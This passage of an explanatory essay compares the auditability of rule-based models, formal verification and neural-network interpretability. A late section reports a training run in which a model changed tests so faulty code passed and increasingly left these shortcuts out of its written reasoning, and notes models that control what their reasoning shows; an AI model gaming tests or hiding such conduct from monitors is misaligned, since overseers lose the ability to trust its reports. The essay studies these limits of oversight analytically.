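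The studies could also have missed a real difference. Each participant answered only one question of each kind per model, so each study had about 160 answers for interpretable models and 160 for black boxes. With so few answers, the studies could easily miss a gap of less than about ten percentage points. Bell and colleagues add that some people misread the second task and named the most important input for the individual student or house.

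Bell and colleagues conclude that people can know what a model does without knowing how it works. That may be enough for a teacher who wants to anticipate ordinary predictions, but it is less useful to someone looking for faults like the asthma rule, where common sense is a poor guide to the model's output.

People do very well on easier questions about what a model relies on. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 inputs. They reduced it to seven inputs and rewrote it in three simpler forms: a sentence, a scorecard and a count of warning signs. They did the same for an equation that detects fraud. When they asked 36 people, mostly AI researchers and finance professionals, how a particular condition affected the prediction, 92% to 100% of answers were correct for every form.

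A reader can answer such a question by finding one item, such as a low last payment, and checking whether it counts towards default. Working out the prediction is harder, and it is impossible from the sentence, which predicts default when total interest received is "high", total payment is "low" and so on, but doesn't state how high or how low. Even the equation did well on this test, so the scores can't show that rules are easier to understand than equations.

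Predicting a model's output and stating its rule are also separate skills. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of each line had an added peak or valley. A heatmap highlighted that stretch with varying accuracy. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more.

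Of the 51 people who had fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly. A person who guessed would do that well less than 1% of the time, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. When Baer and colleagues asked them what pattern the AI used, only 12 mentioned peaks or valleys, nine described a different pattern, and two gave none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words, or may have learned to link a shape with a class without thinking of it as a rule.

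The experiment used heatmaps, not rules, but it shows a weakness of forward simulation as a test, which is that people can pass without being able to say what the model does. Doctors needed to be able to state the asthma rule before they could object to it. A written rule gives readers that statement from the start, and prediction tests don't measure this advantage.

### Which rules people find convincing

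People may also accept or reject a rule because of how it sounds. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls a rule plausible if a user is likely to accept it as an explanation. It distinguishes this from comprehensibility, measured by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but few people would believe it.

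Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules that algorithms had learned in four subject areas. They found no evidence of the preference for shorter rules that many researchers assume, and in two of the areas people weakly preferred longer ones.

They relate this to the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a combination of facts more probable than one of those facts alone. There can't be more people who are under 21 and have a long record than people who are under 21, but the fuller description can seem more likely because it sounds more like a real person. Extra conditions might make a rule more convincing in the same way. Izza and colleagues worried that redundant conditions on a tree's path could distract a doctor, and these results suggest that such conditions could also make the doctor too confident in the explanation.

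Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that short rules help to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data, but they object to the further assumption that people will find the shortest rule most convincing.

People may also prefer a less accurate model. Lumadjeng and colleagues asked participants which version of each model they would use in practice. The 14 respondents with a background in finance or risk chose the sentence in 57% of cases and the scorecard or the count in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the scorecard or the count in 72% and the sentence in 18%. Both groups rarely chose the equation.

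The participants didn't know how accurate each version was. For loan defaults, Lumadjeng and colleagues scored each version on how well it found the few people who default without flagging many who don't. Guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect model 1. The seven-input equation scored 0.89, the sentence 0.64, the scorecard 0.33 and the count 0.30. The forms the AI researchers liked best had therefore lost most of the equation's predictive power. A carefully built scorecard would probably do better, because these split each input at its middle value instead of searching for the best threshold.

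People's sense that they understand a model is an unreliable sign that they do. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, one group saw heatmaps that overlapped only 70% with the right stretch of the line. Their predictions were right 54% of the time, close to guessing, but 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, average accuracy was 69%, and 59% of people agreed that they understood.

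### Why the results differ

Bin Rawshan and colleagues found the same disagreement in earlier research, with some experiments favouring rules, others favouring weights, and some finding no clear difference. Each format makes different things easy to see, which explains much of the disagreement. A tree shows the path for one case, but a reader has to compare all the branches to find the most important input overall. A linear formula shows the overall weights but requires arithmetic for each case. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people were better at working out single outputs with trees. In Bell and colleagues' studies, participants were better at naming the most important input with the linear formula, but often failed to predict the formula's output.

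The studies also differed in how much help people got with the black box. Slack and colleagues supplied a worksheet for every calculation in a neural network small enough to fit on a few pages. Bell and colleagues supplied a ranking of the inputs, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave only predictions and some practice. An interpretable model adds less to people's understanding when the black box comes with a good summary.

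Model size matters too, but most of the experiments covered a narrow range. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees two and three levels deep, or between models with three and six weights. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw none. Slack and colleagues describe six earlier studies of rule sets, with 900 participants, in which more complex rules made people slower but not clearly less accurate. People seem to compensate for complexity by taking more time, which an auditor with hundreds of rules to check may not have.

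Finally, the participants differed in what they knew. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short test on reading the display, so their results describe people who already understood the format. Bell and colleagues' participants knew about schools or houses but had only a few minutes with each model. Most of the other experiments used students or members of the public.

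An auditor would have more training and time than the participants, and would be looking for faults instead of estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest to that position. They saw from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the three-bathroom apartment to expose this fault. They note that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. However, seeing the weights made it harder for their participants to correct the fault.

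## Does the advantage last when the model grows large?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their three-bathroom apartment because the model had only two inputs, both with plain names. A broader model needs many more variables, most of which may have been generated by an algorithm. Critics argue that small rule-based models are readable mainly because they are small and their variables have clear labels, and that a large one would be about as hard to understand as a neural network.

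### A network without its names

The argument about labels comes from an AI safety researcher, Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. It starts with a small Bayesian network. The season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Anyone can follow this, but Wentworth thinks that is largely because of the words on the nodes:

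1. The computer never uses the words. It multiplies entries from tables, and it would get the same answers if "rain" were "X3".
2. The same mathematics could therefore describe something else. The season might affect bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.
3. To interpret a model is to find out what its variables correspond to in the world. In a neural network, for example, researchers might find a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
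4. If we remove the words from a Bayesian network, we have to find the node for trees in the same way, and we are no better at it.

Wentworth concludes that labeling a node "tree" doesn't help us check that the node really tracks trees. The label may even do harm, because readers think they know what the node means, whereas with a neural network they are at least aware that they don't understand the nodes.

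The third step uses a narrow meaning of "interpret". A person can work through a short model without knowing what its variables stand for. People in Slack and colleagues' experiment did so with a decision tree whose inputs were called a, b and c. But they could not have found a fault like the asthma rule. If the rule had been "when X7 is true, the risk of death is lower", no doctor would have objected. Finding such faults is the use of a model that matters most to an auditor, and Wentworth's argument is strongest against that use.

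In a comment on Wentworth's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the main point but thought the title was too strong. Suppose a probabilistic program and a neural network solve the same problem, and neither has labels. If the program has five parameters and the network has 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program has a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can understand either, even though the program is still smaller. Byrnes would claim only that systems built from logic and probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

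Another commenter suggested that a program can have far fewer parameters than a network if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments. The program can also be small if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn, as seems to be true of data on reoffending.

### Names that an auditor can check

Wentworth's argument applies best to variables that an algorithm has invented. The reoffending list, by contrast, uses arrests that someone recorded, and an auditor can find out how they were recorded. She can read the definition of the arrests column, ask whether it includes arrests that led to no charge, and compare a sample of entries with the original files. If 100 randomly chosen entries all match, the error rate is probably below 3%.

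A neural network trained on the same records has the same well-documented inputs, but it also calculates many intermediate values that nobody named or recorded. Researchers can now identify what some of them represent. The rule list has no intermediate values. Every condition is about an input, so an auditor who has checked "prior arrests" and "age" has checked every name in the conditions. Some Bayesian networks fall between the two because they include variables that nobody measured, such as a patient's "stress", and that name is only the designer's guess about what the numbers represent.

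An accurate name can also mislead. "Prior arrests" counts arrests, but a judge may read it as a measure of how much crime someone has committed. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences in one district and one in ten in another. Two 30-year-olds, one from each district, have each committed 20 offences. On average, the first will have four arrests and the second two. With those arrest counts, the reoffending list gives the first a probability of 0.70 and the second 0.10, although they have committed the same number of offences.

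The auditor could not find this from the model alone. She needs to know how the police in each district work, just as the doctors needed to know how hospitals treated asthma. The readable name helps her identify which records to investigate.

### Writing down what everyone knows

Accurate names are less useful when there are too many rules to read. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, note that rule-based models in fields such as medicine often grow to hundreds of rules, which can make them hard to interpret. They propose a graph that shows which inputs matter most to the rules and which matter together. The graph is a post-hoc explanation of the model, so readers must check what it leaves out, as they would with an explanation of a black box.

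Medicine is a narrow subject compared with everything an adult knows. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic program with general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, because writing all its knowledge by hand would be impractical. Programmers could write down that tyres are usually black, but they would also have to cover muddy tyres, white bicycle tyres and other exceptions. An adult knows roughly 20,000 words, so even ten such facts per word would make 200,000 statements. Someone who read one every ten seconds would finish in about 14 working weeks. But an exception to one fact often depends on another, so the reader would also have to check how the statements interact, and they form about 20 billion pairs.

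Cyc is the best-known attempt to write common-sense knowledge in formal logic by hand. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, and over the following decades it grew to tens of millions of statements. A trained reader could understand a single statement, but nobody could read them all. Cyc also never approached the general abilities of today's language models.

The alternative is to write a program that learns the facts. Such a program can be short and clear, but so was the procedure that trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model that most people would call a black box. Reading the program shows how each new example changes the model, but not what the model has learned. If the model stored its knowledge as a graph of probabilities instead of a set of weights, a typical entry might be "node 48,211 makes node 907,344 slightly more likely", which is explicit but doesn't help a reader find out what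 the model has learned about tyres.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues more broadly that models are hard to interpret because of the subject they learn, not because they are made of matrices of numbers. Researchers have worked out exactly how some small networks solve narrow tasks, so matrices can be readable. A network trained on images builds detectors for lines and curves, then for eyes and faces. Text covers everything people can discuss, including things that don't exist, so a model of text has to represent far more. 1a3orn therefore expects any kind of model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 to be very hard to interpret at first.

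Nobody has built a rule-based model that good, so the prediction is untested. It also gives no reason to doubt short models of narrow subjects. A lender predicting defaults from a dozen facts about each applicant doesn't need a model that covers unrelated subjects.

### Building a model so that people can check it

Even if every large model is hard to read, some may be easier to check than others. Computer scientists have proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But if programmers use only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, they can be sure that every program they write will stop, without anyone having to read it, however long it is.

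A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* used this kind of reasoning to defend mathematical proofs of safety. The commenter argued that engineers don't need a method that can verify all software, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable.

Designers of rule-based models have similar options. For example, if they give each variable in a Bayesian network at most one parent, inference stays easy at any size. But such a network can't represent an alarm that both burglaries and earthquakes set off. The restriction also guarantees nothing beyond easy inference, so it doesn't help anyone find out what a particular node in a large network means.

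### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, present as a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier works out whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

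For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the roads, the weather and other drivers. The specification would set a limit on the risk of a collision, and the verifier would have to show that the car stays within it. The AI that drives the car could remain a black box. But people have to be able to trust the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want that part to be interpretable if possible. They rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

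| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data and the design of the AI contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that are "fully audited by human domain experts" |
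| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for controlled settings such as aircraft. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs. They think people may find these programs readable by default, because language models learn from code that people wrote. Such a model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be one of the main difficulties.

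Level 3 is realistic for a program of a few thousand lines. But if a world model had a billion connections and an expert needed one minute to check each, a full audit would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would be a general AI. They propose describing a range of things people might do, without giving probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe whichever happens.

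For example, the world model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. This rule is easy to read and usually true, and nobody has to model what the pedestrian is thinking. However, it means that someone standing two metres from the lane could reach it in two thirds of a second, while a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres. A car that had to be safe under this model would have to slow down for everyone at the edge of the pavement.

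The specification raises the same problem as the arrest count. Nobody has an exact definition of "harm", so engineers may have to substitute something measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can match our judgement well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A city that rewarded its police for lowering people's reoffending scores could get lower scores simply because officers made fewer arrests.

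Dickson argues that engineers have known about the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that we should be very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. One objection is that a guarantee covers only a simplified model of the world. Engineers could guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no bugs that would make it fail, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

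A second objection is that proofs about the world need detailed data on its current state as well as laws of nature. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, replies that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, a safety proof may need only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a more cautious system when they differ.

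A commenter on the same essay asked how anyone could produce such a cautious but true model of human psychology. We know roughly how fast a pedestrian can move, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what a persuasive AI could get people to believe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification for n steps, then it will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

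(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1%, this is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for 100 steps. The calculation supports another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees may hold only for short periods. Defenders reply that short guarantees are still useful if the AI has to pass a new check before it continues.

### World models that language models write

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can write world models as code, mostly for games. Each program takes the current state and an action, and predicts what happens next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that this approach is appealing because people can inspect, rerun and verify the code separately from the language model that wrote it.

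The method works very well when the rules are short and known. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a program for Connect Four, and researchers had the program refined until it predicted every tested move correctly. A standard search method using the program then beat the same language model 29 games to 1 when the model chose its own moves. Even so, according to the paper, a model can predict accurately without supporting good play.

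Games with more complicated rules need much longer programs. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids skulls and collects a key. A language model wrote hundreds of small programs, each for a rule such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". An algorithm then weighted each program based on how well it predicted recorded play, and deleted those with low weights. The resulting model had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes a single program for the whole game, produced fewer than 100 lines, but its version let the player fly around the map and sometimes included bullets that don't exist in the game.

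The longer model, which takes days to read, was more accurate than WorldCoder's, which people could read in a few minutes. On 1,000 random frames of the game, it correctly predicted 76% of the properties of moving objects, such as their speed, compared with 58% for WorldCoder. It got everything right in 31% of frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, so both models made at least one mistake in most frames.

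The 4,000 lines are also harder to audit than the same number of separate rules, because the programs are not semantically modular. When several of them apply, the model combines their probabilities by raising each to the power of its weight θ and multiplying:

p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ × p₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

The symbol ∝ means that we then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one program gives a skull an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right, another gives 60% and 40%, and both have a weight of 1. The products are 0.48 for left and 0.08 for right, so the model's probability for left is 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. Neither program contains that number, so to explain it an auditor has to find every program that applied and look up its weight.

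*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) makes this search easier by giving each law an explicit condition, so only laws whose conditions hold can affect a prediction. Its method learned from a single playthrough of a survival game with random events and outperformed a strong earlier method in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

In both projects, the variables had names before learning began. Khan and colleagues rebuilt their game so that it supplies a list of labelled facts, such as the position of each zombie. Piriyakulkij and colleagues turned each image into a list of objects using separate software that they had to adapt by hand for each game. The learned rules are readable partly because they refer to these named inputs. A system that had to invent variables from raw pixels would face Wentworth's problem.

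Researchers have also tried using short programs to model other agents, the part of the world that worried Dalrymple and colleagues. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to generate many short Python programs that could explain an agent's actions. The method assumes that the agent follows a fixed routine, even if the agent plans ahead or acts partly at random, and a noise term accounts for actions that don't fit. This may work well for habits. But when someone departs from the routine for a good reason, the program treats the departure as noise, and an auditor who reads it won't find the reason.

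Automatic checks can reduce how much people have to read, but they may be weaker than the word "verified" suggests. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it runs and never breaks the conditions its designers declared, such as that a stock of goods can't fall below zero. When a small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none followed the intended rules in every situation. Schwoebel and colleagues warn that a world model with subtly wrong rules would teach those mistakes with confidence.

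Rodionov (2026) used a more demanding check in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. An AI agent played unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, wrote a Python model of each game, and tested whether the model reproduced everything the agent had seen so far. The agent fully solved 15 of 25 games. But a model can match every past observation and still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't encountered.

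In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov tested whether agents need the explicit program. Some agents had to maintain one. Others had to keep only a written description of the game, but could still run code. With the strongest language model at its highest setting, agents that kept only a description completed every level of the same 25 games and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Agents that maintained and checked a program scored higher and also succeeded at a lower setting, so the program was useful but not essential. A developer who cares only about winning may not think a program is worth the extra computing.

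### A proof of 17 million lines

People can sometimes check explicit steps that none of them could read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only the code and a four-page note.

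Every line of the proof is explicit, as in a rule list, but reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work. Nevertheless, Lean's users certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

1. Experts had carefully checked the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
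2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

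Only the first of the four grounds required anyone to read mathematics, and there was little to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the supporting steps. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise write that people don't have to understand an AI system or the proof that it is safe if they understand the verifier, which may need only a few hundred lines of code.

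Even a checked proof can leave people without an explanation. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported five days after the release that mathematicians still had no complete human account of the argument.

An auditor could use the same approach on a rule list with a million rules. For example, a computer might prove that a lender's model never lowers an applicant's score because her income has risen. The auditor would have to read only that claim and trust the proof checker.

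Mathematicians can define everything in the Riemann hypothesis exactly, but many of an auditor's questions are about people. For example, a computer could prove that a pneumonia model always gives patients with asthma a lower risk than similar patients without it, but it couldn't prove from the model alone that this is dangerous, because the rules don't describe how hospitals treated those patients.

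## How much can now be read from a neural network?

The case for rule-based models depends partly on how hard black-box models are to read. In 2023, researchers could describe what a language model's neurons did in only a few cases. By late 2026, they could describe most of the neurons in some large models and trace how particular neurons lead to a particular word. They still can't show that they have found everything that matters in a large network, whereas anyone can read all of a short rule list.

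### From a neuron to a concept

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. Each neuron in a language model also has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers. The model multiplies this list by the activation and adds the result to a running total, which it uses to calculate a score for every possible next word. Suppose a neuron's output vector raises the score of "John" by 0.5 for each unit of activation. An activation of 2 then raises the score by 1, which multiplies the odds of "John" by about 2.7 if later layers don't change this effect.

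Researchers can link a neuron to a concept in these steps:

1. They run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages where the neuron fires most strongly.
2. A person or a language model writes a short description of what those passages have in common.
3. They test whether the description predicts when the neuron fires in new passages.
4. They work out which words the neuron's output vector makes more likely.
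5. They switch the neuron off and measure how the network's output changes.

This matches parts of the network to things in the world, which Wentworth saw as the real work of interpretation. To trace a computation, researchers start from an answer, find the neurons that contributed most to it, and then find the earlier neurons that made those fire. They call the result a circuit.

For several years, many researchers avoided working with neurons directly because a single neuron often fires on unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, fired on pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers instead trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity as a longer list of simpler features. But the autoencoder only approximates the network, so it can misrepresent it, like other post-hoc explanations. In *Language Model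 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, which suggests the autoencoder may be unnecessary. They therefore built a method that traces circuits through the neurons.

### The neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so an auditor who read only that description would not have learned what the neuron does.

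The example explains one step towards the answer. It doesn't show how earlier neurons detected that the prompt was about that tool, or whether this neuron is necessary for a correct answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can make sense of them, but no single neuron contains the fact the way one line of a rule list contains a probability.

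### How many neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image network, were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were. Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things first detected one thing, then others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

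A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two sides, or poles, separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata calls the new figure a working hypothesis from preliminary audits. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Someone who counted those as separate jobs, or gave more importance to weak firing, would get a lower percentage.

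Shone and Dunlap measured how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same time, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations word by word. These estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching off the neuron.

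The 95% accuracy is for distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text, so it is less useful to an auditor who wants to search a large collection. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and 4,995 where it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

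### What an auditor would still lack

A network with a million neurons has two million poles. Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, 40,000 to 80,000 of them would remain unexplained. A fault could lie in any of these, or in a rare use of a neuron that researchers think they understand. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for "Colorado" that has a rare second mode for "tornado". If such a mode accounted for one in 1,000 of a neuron's firings, an auditor who read 100 random examples would miss it about 90% of the time.

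The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions based on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

Accurate descriptions of single neurons also don't show how the neurons work together. In a neural network that predicts risk for pneumonia patients, for example, one neuron might respond to asthma and another to old age. A doctor could know both facts and still not know whether asthma lowers the predicted risk, because that depends on what later layers do with the two activations. Asthma might lower the predicted risk for young patients and raise it for old ones.

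There are fewer possible interactions than it first appears, because most activations at any moment are weak. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they tested. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This still left 320 active neurons in each layer for each piece of text, roughly a word. A model with 40 such layers would have 12,800 active neurons, which form about 82 million pairs.

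Larger models make this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about 20-fold. The loss is also an average, so a model could stay within this limit without the neurons behind a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million.

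Some explanations may be convincing but false. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Tigges and colleagues do include comparisons with random directions in the network.

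Testing the network's behaviour can't provide a guarantee either. If an auditor tries 10,000 random prompts and finds no fault, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.03%. A system that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail 300 times. By contrast, a computer can check every possible case for a short rule list with yes-or-no inputs.

Reading neurons is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. An auditor who only questioned such a model might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Examining neurons also helped an auditor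 find behaviours that researchers had trained into models. However, classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better than neurons at detecting harmful text.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates numbers inside the model into words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes the J-lens as likely to be useful but limited in audits, for example for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour. An auditor would have to test those hypotheses by other means.

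### Why written reasoning is not a reliable record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this far more easily than she can trace neurons. But the reasoning is itself an output of the network and isn't guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced the answer.

Training can make the written reasoning less complete. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also penalized writing about them. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training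 to 36.4% by the end. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%.

If this means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number not mentioned in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. An auditor who searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

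When Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process in a comparable run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy avoids making the reasoning a less complete record of shortcuts, but the model already left about one in nine unmentioned at the start.

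Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. Written reasoning can still expose a fault, since most shortcuts appeared even in the penalised model's reasoning. But an auditor can't treat reasoning with no sign of a fault as evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

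### Turning forests and networks into rules

Developers can also convert a black box into rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) does this with models that predict household income from a survey of 4,000 people. It measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for, on people left out of the training data. A single tree with four rules reached 0.28, while a combination of 500 trees reached 0.55. Each of those 500 trees can have 64 leaves, so a full description can take 32,000 rules.

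Their method treats each path through each tree as a candidate rule. It can cut a path short to remove conditions, and it searches for a small set of weighted rules that together predict income well. Ten rules reached an R² of 0.50, only 0.05 less than with the full set, even though more than 99.9% of the rules had been discarded. On wind data, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. These rules are not semantically modular, because the model adds up the contributions of all the rules that match a case, but an auditor can work through a sum of ten terms.

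The R² figures measure accuracy, not how closely the rules match the 500 trees. Two yes-or-no models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree in up to 40% of cases. Such disagreement doesn't matter if a bank uses the ten rules and throws the trees away. If it keeps using the trees, the rules an auditor reads may give different decisions from the ones the bank made.

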